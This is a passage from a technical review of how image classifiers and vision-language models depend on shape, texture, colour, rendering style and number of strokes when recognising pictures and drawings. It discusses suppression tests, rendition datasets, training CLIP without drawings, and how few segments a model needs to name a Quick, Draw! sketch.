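
ViT stands for vision transformer, an architecture that compares patches from all over the picture, and this version of CLIP uses one too.

The basic ResNet50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the fur inside each tile intact, so a model that relied mainly on texture should have lost little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test may have made this look like a preference for texture.

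Two details of the test make the 27.6% harder to interpret. Shuffling creates artificial edges between tiles, so Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges over unshuffled photographs as a control. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with real shuffling, so the edges do a lot of harm but don't explain the whole loss. The 0.5 threshold also affects the result. When the model's top category counted as its answer whatever the probability, the figure without local shape rose from 27.6% to 36.1%.

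The same architecture kept 61.8% when trained with a modern recipe, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how much a model needs local shape. But modern recipes often erase parts of the training pictures or mix pieces of different ones, so this result may simply reflect training on broken pictures.

CLIP came closest to people in both shape tests and in the texture test. When colour was removed, only EfficientNet, another CNN, came closer, keeping 98.7% of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions makes a model rely more on a picture's meaning and less on low-level detail. They may be right, but CLIP also learned from far more pictures than most of the other models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from that of the amount of data.

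An average over categories can also hide exceptions. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that the model depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of them, and more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%. It depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebra, corn and spider's web, and unusually heavily on colour for classes such as sunglasses and coffeepots. A result for cats in general is therefore only a rough guide to how the model recognises a zebra, and probably to how it recognises a heavily striped cat.

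Weakening two of the three attributes at once comes closer to testing whether the third is enough on its own. Networks pretrained on ImageNet kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained. An orange patch alone is unlikely to be enough to identify a cat, even if orange helps alongside other evidence.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

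A model that has trained on other kinds of picture can need other attributes. Burgert and colleagues compared five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images, always with a ResNet50. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they corrected the accuracies for guessing:

relative accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance)

With 16 classes, chance accuracy is 6.25%. Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is low. It would lower the basic ResNet50's accuracy without local shape from 27.6% to about 22.5%, but its accuracy without colour only from 92.4% to about 91.9%.

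On ordinary photographs, weakening shape reduced performance the most, while smoothing the texture or removing the colour had little effect. On most of the medical collections, removing colour reduced performance substantially. This makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour is part of the diagnosis. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays, which are already grey. On satellite images, weakening texture reduced performance on every collection, and removing colour also mattered. Fields and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above and often have no outline of their own.

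Some of this comes from how the models were trained. The medical and satellite networks in the main comparison were trained only on images from their own field. When Burgert and colleagues instead used satellite networks first trained on ImageNet, the performance loss from weakening texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, and the loss from weakening shape grew by up to 7%. Two models could therefore do the same task equally well but fail on different altered versions of a drawing.

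### Unequal damage

When suppressing an attribute lowers a model's accuracy, the model may have relied heavily on that attribute, or the suppression method may have badly damaged the picture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, July 2026) argues that earlier suppression tests could not distinguish between these explanations. Measuring how well edges and fine detail are preserved doesn't solve the problem. Shifting a picture of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores because the edges no longer line up with the original, but the cat is still easy to recognise.

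Their Semantic Degradation Index measures instead how much harder it becomes to tell the categories apart. It works as follows:

1. A program divides each unaltered photograph into overlapping regions of three sizes, 21 in all, and measures the coarse and fine patterns in each region. It uses fixed formulas for this, not a trained network.
2. It finds up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Each photograph becomes a point in the resulting space.
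3. It computes the separability J of the categories, which is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread of the photographs around their own category's average.
4. It puts the altered photographs into the same space and computes J again.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J is 2.0 for the originals and 1.2 after blurring, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before.

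Jiang and colleagues applied each operator at many strengths and compared the accuracy that remained at similar values of the index. Some made-up numbers show how this can reverse a conclusion:

| Index | Accuracy kept after weakening texture | Accuracy kept after weakening shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 30% |

In every row, weakening texture lowers accuracy more than weakening shape does. Comparing mild texture suppression (80%) with severe shape suppression (30%) would wrongly suggest that the model needs shape more.

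Their real results had this pattern. They tested five CNNs on the same kind of benchmark as Burgert and colleagues used, with 800 photographs in 16 categories. At comparable values of the index, weakening texture reduced the accuracy of all five more than weakening shape did, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

Jiang and colleagues changed the operators as well as the matching. They used Gaussian blur for texture and grid distortion, which stretches and bends the picture, for shape. At one representative strength of each, before any matching, blur reduced accuracy more than distortion did in four of the five CNNs. ResNet50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after distortion. Only EfficientNet kept more after blurring. The new operators may therefore account for much of the reversal. Measuring tile shuffling and the bilateral filter on the new scale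 would show how much.

The new operators also test slightly different things. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, so it softens contours along with fur. On one edge measure, Burgert and colleagues found 0.86 after bilateral filtering but only 0.58 after Gaussian blur. Part of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attributed to texture could therefore be a loss of shape. Grid distortion is gentler than shuffling in that it keeps an ear whole and attached to the head. A CNN might cope well with a bent ear and badly with one cut in half, so both studies could be right about what they measured.

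The index can make the original categories look better separated than they are. Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to the same 800 photographs that serve as the baseline, after reducing the measurements to as many as 512 numbers per photograph, which is a lot for so few photographs. A neural network also doesn't use these measurements, so operators that do equal damage on this scale may remove different amounts of the information a network could have used. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operators, models, photographs and measurements they used.

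I think the matched comparison is the better design, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether CNNs need texture more than shape. Calling a model "texture-biased" or "shape-biased" can mislead unless the test is named.

### Grey, wrong and covering colours

The two suppression studies agree better about colour. Greyscale reduced accuracy less than any other alteration for all ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested. The five CNNs kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average and the five vision transformers 96.1%. However, they didn't match greyscale with the other operators on the index, because its strength can't be varied. Colour may look unimportant partly because a greyscale photograph still shows shading, fur and contours.

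Greyscale also tests only the effect of missing colour. To test the effect of wrong colour, Burgert and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue values, which can turn an orange cat blue but leaves all the contours in place. The results were mostly similar to those for greyscale. The notable exception was a collection of skin lesion images, where wrong colours harmed performance more than missing ones.

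When a test hides part of an image, the colour of the covering matters. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) laid bars over photographs of objects. The bars were black or had a colour taken from the object or the background. Older CNNs did worst with black bars. People did worst with background colours, but the difference was small (85.5% correct, compared with 87.4% for black). A test that covers a cat's stripes to find out whether a model needs them should therefore try more than one covering colour.

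### From photographs to drawings

Most drawings have little texture to suppress. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, smoothed away the fine detail in several image collections and measured how similar each picture remained to its original, with 1 meaning identical. Sketches scored 0.999, anime faces 0.821 and photographs of dogs 0.699. If a model still recognises a sketch after this kind of smoothing, that shows very little about whether it needs texture, because the picture has hardly changed. Testing a black pen drawing in greyscale shows equally little about colour because, like the chest X-rays, the drawing has no colour to remove.

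Sawada and colleagues also compared an ordinary CNN with one whose filters cover a wider area, which makes it rely more on shape. They retrained only the last layer of each network for each collection:

| | Ordinary CNN | CNN with wider filters |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Photographs of dogs | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The wider filters made the network a little better at recognising drawings but much worse at telling dog breeds apart, where fur is useful. A network's reliance on texture in photographs is therefore weak evidence of what it can do with a drawing. Another method, which takes less compute, makes a network rely more on shape without changing its filters. It slightly lowered accuracy on both sketches and anime faces, so relying more on shape doesn't always help with drawings.

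The operators can also go wrong on a drawing. Blur strong enough to remove fur from a photograph may also remove a thin whisker, which is a part and not a texture. The stripes on a cartoon cat are a repeating pattern, so they count as texture, but a bilateral filter may leave them alone because they have strong edges. If you shuffle the tiles of a small drawing on a large white page, many tiles will be blank, and the damage will depend on where the grid cuts the lines. Anyone who uses these operators on drawings would have to check again what each one destroys.

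A model can also fail on a drawing because drawings are unfamiliar to it. Before they made their hybrids, Geirhos and colleagues tested the same CNNs on greyscale photographs, black silhouettes and pictures reduced to edges. The CNNs recognised the greyscale versions about as well as the originals, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edges. They could have failed because the texture was missing or because they had trained only on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues warn that CNNs cope badly with unfamiliar kinds of picture, and this was one reason they switched to hybrids, which look more like photographs.

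Vision-language models have less trouble with simple drawings. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with healthy adults on 51 tests of vision. The models matched or beat people at straightforward recognition, which included outlines and silhouettes of objects. Those pictures have no surface texture or informative colour, so shape alone was enough for many common objects. The models did significantly worse than people when they had to recognise shapes across changes in texture or outline style, so the style of rendering may matter even when colour and texture don't.

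Results from photographs are a weaker guide to how models use colour in drawings. CLIP kept 98.4% of its accuracy on greyscale photographs, but a drawing made of a few lines offers much less other evidence, so colour might determine the model's answer. Alternatively, a model that has seen many illustrations may have learned to ignore the fill, because an illustrator can paint a cat any colour. Outline drawings are well suited to testing this. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses black-and-white outlines of everyday objects because an experimenter can add colour to them in a controlled way. Its models had to judge colours, not name objects, but the same kind of drawing would work for naming.

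A test for colour needs several fills, including white. Suppose a model labels a drawing of a cat "cat" when the fill is orange, white or blue, but "frog" when it is green. The model doesn't need orange to recognise the cat, since it also succeeds with white and blue. The green fill creates a cue conflict, and the model follows the colour instead of the shape.

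## Does a model need a particular style of rendering?

A photograph, an oil painting, a cartoon and a pencil sketch can all show the same cat. They differ in style of rendering, which is an attribute of the whole picture, and changing the style usually changes several other attributes too. The sketch has no fur or orange fill, and its outline may be crooked. If a model still labels the sketch "cat", it didn't need any of the features the sketch leaves out, at least for that drawing and that list of labels. If the model fails, you can't tell which of the missing features it needed.

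A sketch also gives the model less information. *SketchTransfer* (2019) points out that the only clear difference between a sketched cat and a sketched dog is often that the cat has pointed ears and the dog has round ones.

### The same objects in other styles

Researchers test whether a model depends on style by collecting pictures of the same object classes in other styles. This works well for classifiers trained on ImageNet, because its annotators were told to collect photographs, not paintings or drawings, according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021).

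*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), which has 30,000 pictures, including cartoons, paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys, across 200 classes. Its creators favoured classes that artists often depict, such as strawberries, over classes like radiators. They also wanted to avoid near-identical classes such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers, so the wrong answers are easier to rule out than in ImageNet as a whole.

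*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset of 345 common objects, each shown in six kinds of picture: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, and doodles from the online game *Quick, Draw!*

Older classifiers do badly on all this. A standard ResNet-50 gets only 36.1% of ImageNet-R right, as *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports. *Learning to Combine* (2020) gives DomainNet scores for a network that learned from five kinds of picture and then had to classify the sixth without any adjustment:

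| Kind of picture left out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 41.6% |
| Clip art | 39.6% |
| Paintings | 33.9% |
| Sketches | 23.1% |
| Doodles | 11.8% |
| Infographics | 8.2% |

Even photographs reached only 41.6%, so the low scores don't all come from an unfamiliar style. Infographics probably did worst because they surround the object with text and other graphics.

CLIP does much better on such collections, but two details affect its scores. First, the candidate labels can mention the style. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, tests CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch with labels of the form "This is a sketch of a cat", but uses "This is a photo of" for ordinary photographs. This wording doesn't favour any class, but it gives the model the style of the images.

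The collections also contain some pictures in the wrong style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) checked 1,000 pictures from each collection by hand. Among DomainNet's "paintings" they found 101 that were photographs or close to it, and another 104 that they couldn't classify either way. A model that can recognise only photographs will get some of these right, so its score will overstate how well it handles other styles.

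### Where a photograph classifier loses the drawing

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, looked inside a network to find out why it fails on drawings. They took photographs of 42 objects, and a professional artist made a drawing and a sketch of each. The drawings kept the contours of the photographs but not their colour and texture. The sketches were rougher, with distorted contours and some features at the wrong size. People typed a one-word name for each picture, and the classifier VGG-16 chose from ImageNet's labels:

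| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, training on repainted photographs | 79% | 50% | 14% |

The 2% is one sketch out of 42. The model in the last row was trained on the repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues, which make texture useless as a clue. This training helped a lot with the drawings, so reliance on texture explains part of the failure, but the model still got half of them wrong.

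Singer and colleagues then compared how the network arranges the objects at each stage of processing:

1. For every pair of photographs, they computed 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the activations for the two pictures. A cat and a dog should get a low value, and a cat and a hammer a high one.
2. They did the same for every pair of drawings.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of values. A high correlation means that the stage arranges drawings much as it arranges photographs.

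This correlation rose through the early and middle stages, then fell sharply towards the end. The correlation between photographs and sketches was lower throughout and approached zero just before the output. No such fall occurred in an untrained copy of the network with random weights, so learning from photographs must have caused the fall.

The late stages still held information about the drawings. A simple classifier trained on the late activations for drawings could distinguish man-made objects from natural ones, but one trained on the activations for photographs couldn't do this for drawings. So the information was in a form that the network's final layers, trained only on photographs, could not use. When Singer and colleagues retrained just the later layers on ImageNet-Sketch, the network did as well on drawings as on photographs. It still did poorly on the sketches, so distorted contours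 seem harder to handle than missing colour and texture.

The human brain doesn't seem to need extra time for drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* found that information about an object's category appears about as quickly for a drawing as for a colour photograph.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) tested networks much newer than VGG-16 in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* They used 24 objects and other items, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and an arrangement of simple shapes, such as a fish made from an ellipse and a triangle. The networks performed impressively, but not as well as people.

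### Sketches against the clock

*SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) collected quick sketches from ordinary people, whereas Singer's artist could take time over each one. The benchmark aimed to provide sketches of the same objects at several levels of detail, which earlier collections didn't offer. It covers 128 kinds of object, such as lions and banjos, with 16 photographs of each. Over 5,500 participants saw a photograph and the object's name, and drew the object within 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. They could not add text or a background. This produced 89,797 usable sketches, and people with less time drew fewer strokes.

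A program called CLIPasso made another 8,192 sketches from the same photographs, with a limit of 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes. It treats each stroke as a curve and adjusts the curves until CLIP's activations for the sketch are close to those for the photograph.

About 1,700 people then named a sample of the human sketches, with up to five guesses per sketch from a list of 1,854 labels. Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the answers for each kind of object and time limit, and computed three measures. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the intended label. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread:

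H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to label i. H is 0 if everybody gives the same answer, right or wrong. The third measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the wrong answers are close in meaning to the right one, as "tiger" is to "lion". The results for people were:

| Time to draw | Accuracy | Entropy | Closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
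| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

These accuracies are far below the 90% for Singer's sketches, but nine out of ten of these amateurs drew with a mouse or trackpad, and the naming task was strict because the extra guesses also went into the pool. The trend is more informative than the accuracies themselves. As sketches get sparser, people become less accurate and agree less, but their wrong answers still tend to be related to the right one.

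The 17 models showed the same trend on all three measures. But instead of using the models' own labels, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a new final classifier on each model's late-stage activations for part of the sketches. This helps the models considerably, because it removes the step at which Singer and colleagues found that VGG-16 went wrong on drawings. The new classifiers also chose from only the 128 correct labels, while people chose from 1,854, so comparing the raw accuracies of models and people would be meaningless.

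Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether models and people find the same sketches easy, ambiguous or misleading. All the models agreed with people to some degree, but even the best agreed with people far less than people agreed with one another, on all three measures. CLIP was among the most accurate models and the closest to people. In *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, Mukherjee and Rogers (2025) also found that, of five networks, one trained on pictures with descriptions best explained which line drawings people judged to be similar.

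The program CLIPasso made sketches that people recognised about as well as human sketches of the same kind of object. Its 32-stroke sketches also got similar labels to the human ones, including similar wrong labels, but the labels diverged when it used only 4 strokes. The strokes that preserve most of what CLIP responds to are apparently not the ones a person would choose when only a few are allowed. But this is only one program, and a four-second limit on a person isn't quite the same constraint as a four-stroke limit on a program.

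### Why CLIP copes with drawings

CLIP might recognise a sketched cat because it has an abstract representation of cats that doesn't depend on style, or simply because the internet images it was trained on included many drawings of cats.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing the drawings from a 200-million-picture version of LAION, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. They labelled 19,000 pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, based mainly on whether they kept fine, realistic texture. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with a strict threshold so that few pictures ended up in the wrong group. At least 7.9% of the LAION pictures, or about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

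They trained new CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The table shows their average accuracy on the usual test collections, after the removal of pictures in the wrong style:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

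Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. On the uncleaned test collections, accuracy fell less, from 40.7% to 22.0%, which is expected if some of the "renditions" there are really photographs. Putting back only the clear renditions restored the accuracy (third row), so the loss was not due to the lack of ambiguous pictures, such as collages, which the photographs-only set also leaves out.

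More photographs don't seem to solve the problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 4 and 57 million pictures, and at every size the model trained without renditions was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the other model on most rendition collections. Commercial models train on far more pictures, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one because the ratio stayed steady over that range.

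An earlier study seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP's accuracy hardly fell when the study removed pictures from LAION that closely resembled the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions remained in that training set. CLIP didn't need to have seen a near-copy of a test drawing, but it could still have learned from millions of other drawings.

These results suggest that much of CLIP's tolerance of style comes from training on that style. CLIP may still have some abstract representation, since 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Some of that accuracy may come from leaks, because sorting with even 95% to 98% precision would leave one to three million pictures in the set that aren't clean photographs. But CLIP does seem to learn something from photographs that carries over to renditions, since models trained on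 more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

### Knowing the style but not the sketched object

A model may have seen thousands of sketches, and thousands of photographs of cats, but never a sketch of a cat. If it can combine the two, it must treat style and object as separate to some extent. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models to find out. They mixed a base set of mostly photographs with pictures from DomainNet and always tested on sketches of the same group of classes:

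| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Also clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Also sketches of other classes that were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Also sketches of other classes that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Also sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped models recognise sketches even when the training set had no sketches, though some of those styles, such as clip art and doodles, are related to sketches. Adding sketches of other objects helped further, but only if those objects weren't possible answers in the test. Kempf and colleagues suspect that if every sketch in training shows one of a few classes, the model can learn the shortcut that a sketch must be one of those. That would make it less likely to label a sketched cat "cat",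 because the cats in training appeared only in other styles, such as photographs and paintings.

A model trained on doodles of some classes correctly recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% from classes it had seen only in other styles. Its internal processing of doodles also had less in common with its processing of other styles, so it had apparently learned to recognise doodles as a separate task. A result for one style of drawing therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both consist of black lines on white.

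*What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) found that training on paintings made networks more robust, while training on sparse line sketches and doodles could make them less robust.

Pajot and colleagues found that the size of the training set was a better predictor of how closely a network matched people than its architecture or number of parameters. The smallest training set they compared was ImageNet, and the largest was a version of LAION, which also contains many more drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that extra photographs alone didn't close the gap, so the variety of styles may account for some of the effect of size.

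### Separating style from content in an embedding

CLIP's embeddings don't fully separate style from content, so editing an embedding to change "watercolour" can also change "cat". *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) describes several attempts to separate such properties with a linear projection, which re-expresses the embedding along a new set of directions, but these attempts only partly succeeded.

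*SCFlow* (2025) measured the overlap in two ways. Normalised mutual information measures how well clusters of the embeddings match the true labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The Fisher discriminant ratio divides the distance between groups by the spread within them. Both can be computed with the embeddings grouped by style or by content, meaning the objects or scenes. CLIP's groups overlapped considerably. A learned transformation of the embeddings raised both measures for style and content, and its discriminant ratio for style was about ten times CLIP's. An embedding trained specifically for style did well on style but failed on content.

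Other models keep less of the style. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn without captions, by producing similar embeddings for altered versions of the same picture. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) tested DINOv2 by taking one picture and checking whether those with the nearest embeddings shared its content or its style. DINOv2 was good at finding pictures with the same content but poor at finding pictures with the same style. As with CLIP, a learned transformation made pictures with the same style easier to find, so DINOv2 had kept some information about style.

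*StyleDecoupler* (2026) uses this difference to isolate style. It treats CLIP's embedding as style plus content and DINO's as mostly content, and after aligning the two it removes from CLIP's embedding the part that points in DINO's direction. What remains should be mostly style. The method deliberately leaves in some of the overlap, with a weight

α = max(0, 1 − sin θ)

where θ is the angle between the style and content directions. If they are at right angles, α is 0 and nothing of the overlap stays. The more they point the same way, the more of it the method keeps, because some styles really do go with some subjects.

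These measures show that information about style and content is present and that a program can separate the two, but not that the model ignores style when it names a picture. For example, Kempf and colleagues found that when some training captions mentioned the style, the embeddings of doodles ended up far from those of other pictures. When they used only captions that didn't mention it, the doodle embeddings were much closer to the rest, but accuracy on doodles of unseen classes stayed near zero, at 0.7%.

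### Could a style be necessary?

None of these studies tests whether a model needs a particular style to recognise a class. Their classes are mostly everyday objects and animals, which people photograph, paint and sketch, so no single style could be part of what defines them. A cartoon character would be a better test, because it exists mainly as a drawing in one style, and nearly all training pictures would show it that way. The doodle results give some reason to expect a model to fail on a realistic painting of the character.

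If a model failed to recognise a cartoon mouse in a realistic painting, that wouldn't prove it needed the cartoon style. A realistic painting tends to shrink the eyes and ears and thin out the gloves, and the model may have needed those features as originally drawn. To test the style alone, the tester would have to keep the proportions and clothes, change only the rendering, and see whether the model still gives the character's name or just answers "mouse".

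## How few strokes and parts does a model need to name a drawing?

A model naming a black pen drawing of a cat can use only the lines. To find out how many lines a model needs, some researchers simplify a drawing step by step until the model can't name it. But a count of lines doesn't show whether the ears or the whiskers made the difference, so others have tried to measure how much each stroke matters or to list the parts in a recognisable drawing. Most of this work uses quick sketches by amateurs, and one study also gives the models the sketches as code.

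### Simplifying a drawing until the model fails

Freitas, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Drawing Identification Complexity Is Invariant to Modality in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the simplest drawing from which a vision-language model can still name an object. Their drawings came from the game *Quick, Draw!*, which gives players 20 seconds to draw a word. The game stores each stroke, or continuous movement of the pen, as a series of points joined by straight segments. They chose 20 of the game's 345 objects, including cat, house, car and envelope, and used about 50 drawings of each, all of which the game's own network had recognised.

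To simplify the strokes they used the Ramer–Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which drops points that hardly affect the shape of a line:

1. It draws a straight line from the first point of the stroke to the last.
2. It finds the point of the stroke that lies farthest from this line.
3. If that distance is below a threshold ε, it drops every point in between, which leaves a single segment.
4. Otherwise it keeps the farthest point, splits the stroke there and repeats the procedure on both halves.

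Suppose a cat's ear runs through the points (0, 0), (10, 1), (20, 20), (30, 2) and (40, 0), on a canvas about 256 units wide. The tip of the ear is 20 units from the horizontal line between the first and last points. With ε = 13, the algorithm keeps the tip. It drops the points on either side, which are only about 6 units from the lines joining the tip to the two ends, so the ear goes from four segments to two. With ε = 27, the algorithm drops the tip as well, and the ear becomes a single horizontal segment.

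Freitas and colleagues simplified each drawing by raising the threshold, ε, until every stroke was a single segment. One car has 48 segments at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 13, 12 at ε = 27 and 7 at ε = 46. They showed each version to six models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Pixtral Large), once as a picture and once as code that lists the points' coordinates in a graphics language called TikZ. The models answered in free text.

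The measure comes from machine teaching, a theory about the least evidence that a teacher has to give a learner. The teaching size of an object c is

TS(c) = the smallest |S| among drawings S of c that the model names correctly in at least ρ × N of N trials

|S| is the number of segments in the drawing. Freitas and colleagues set N to 50 and ρ to 0.5, so a drawing passes if the model names it correctly in at least 25 of 50 trials. Repetition is necessary because the model's answer can change between trials at the setting they used. To save trials, they ran this test only on versions that the model had named correctly in a first attempt.

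### A cat in nine segments

Some of the teaching sizes for pictures were:

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat | 9 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tree | 7 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Door | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Car | 14 | 10 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 25 |

The models agree closely about houses and cats, but Pixtral needed more than twice as many segments for a car as Gemini did.

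Freitas and colleagues report a mean teaching size of 6.73 segments for pictures and 11.46 for code. Averaging all the values in their tables gives higher figures, about 9.0 for pictures and 12.2 for code. Part of the difference between formats could come from which objects are counted, since only 11 of the 20 have a teaching size in code for any model, compared with 19 as pictures. But pictures still need fewer segments across the 32 combinations of model and object that worked in both formats, averaging about 7.5 compared with 12.2 for code.

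Objects that were simple as pictures also tended to be simple as code, and Freitas and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be a property of the object, regardless of format. The evidence for this is thin. The rankings of objects by simplicity in the two formats matched perfectly for Llama and Pixtral, but they covered only three objects for Llama and two for Pixtral. For GPT-4o, they covered five objects and were uncorrelated.

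The teaching size describes the best case, not a typical drawing. GPT-4o named one tree of four segments correctly in 48 of 50 trials, but Freitas and colleagues put accuracy at about 0.3% for pictures with at most four segments and about 50% for pictures with 30 to 69. The 0.3% looks surprisingly low next to the roughly 1% they give for the sparsest code, since pictures did better than code overall. However, an apple drawn in one stroke becomes a single straight line, which nobody could name.

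The teaching size can be too high because someone might draw a simpler cat than any of the 50 or so in the sample. It can be too low because the search picks the smallest drawing that passes, and some drawings pass by luck. A drawing that a model would name correctly 40% of the time in the long run still has about a 10% chance of reaching the 25 out of 50 needed to pass. Llama's seven-segment sun passed with exactly 25.

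The study also counted loose matches as correct. The accepted answers for "car" include "police car", but also "tractor" and "tank". "Whale" is accepted for "fish", and "computer monitor" for "television". Accepting only the exact object would give larger teaching sizes.

Models also guess common words when a drawing is unclear. Freitas and colleagues estimated each word's familiarity from its frequency in books. The correlation between this frequency and how often the models gave the word as a wrong answer was 0.91 for drawings in code and 0.43 for pictures. Claude correctly named a three-segment house in code in 26 of 50 trials, but "house" was also one of the most common wrong answers. Llama recognised 78% of cats in code and 68% in pictures, although it recognised almost nothing else in code except houses. A model that answers "cat" whenever it is unsure will have a small teaching size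 for cats, whatever the drawing contains.

All six models date from around 2024, and newer ones may get by with fewer segments.

### Lines that the method can't remove

The simplification straightens strokes but never deletes one. The cat that Freitas and colleagues print as an example has eight strokes with 20 segments in total. One stroke of 12 segments outlines the head, including both ears, and six strokes of one segment each appear to be the whiskers. The algorithm flattens the ears but leaves the whiskers unchanged, so they make up six of the eight segments that remain at the end. If the model fails along the way, it needed something in the outline, but the test can't show whether it also needed the whiskers.

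Freitas and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because they look for the simplest drawing and another player may have drawn a cat without whiskers. That is a fair defence of the teaching size as a number, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which lines of a particular drawing are necessary.

*Computer-Aided Multi-Stroke Character Simplification by Stroke Removal* (2025) deletes whole strokes from written characters. For each number k, it tries every way of removing k strokes and keeps the version that a classifier most confidently assigns to the original character. There are 924 ways to remove six strokes from a 12-stroke character.

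The best version of a character with four strokes removed sometimes contains a stroke that is missing from the best version with three removed. Removing strokes one at a time, least useful first, can therefore miss the best short version. Which strokes can be removed also depends on the other characters on the list, because a stroke that distinguishes two similar characters has to stay.

Adding strokes can matter as much as removing them. The program in *Stroke of Surprise* (2026) designs sketches whose subject changes when strokes are added or removed. In one, the first set of strokes depicts a rabbit. Adding a second set turns the picture into Einstein, and then removing the first set leaves a horse. The first set is enough to depict a rabbit on its own, but not when combined with the second. Because an optimisation program arranged the strokes to produce this effect, the example shows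 that such drawings exist but doesn't show that they are common.

### Scoring strokes instead of pixels

A teaching size counts every segment equally. *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each stroke a value for its influence on the model's answer. The method starts from the same gradients as many saliency maps, but for each stroke it keeps only the gradients at pixels on that stroke, so a whisker gets one value and the blank paper around it gets none.

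A finer version gives a value to each point along a stroke. This is harder, because an ordinary drawing program colours each pixel either black or white. Moving a point very slightly usually changes no pixel at all, so the gradient would be zero. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore draw the lines with soft edges. The amount of ink at a pixel is

ink = σ(2 − 5d)

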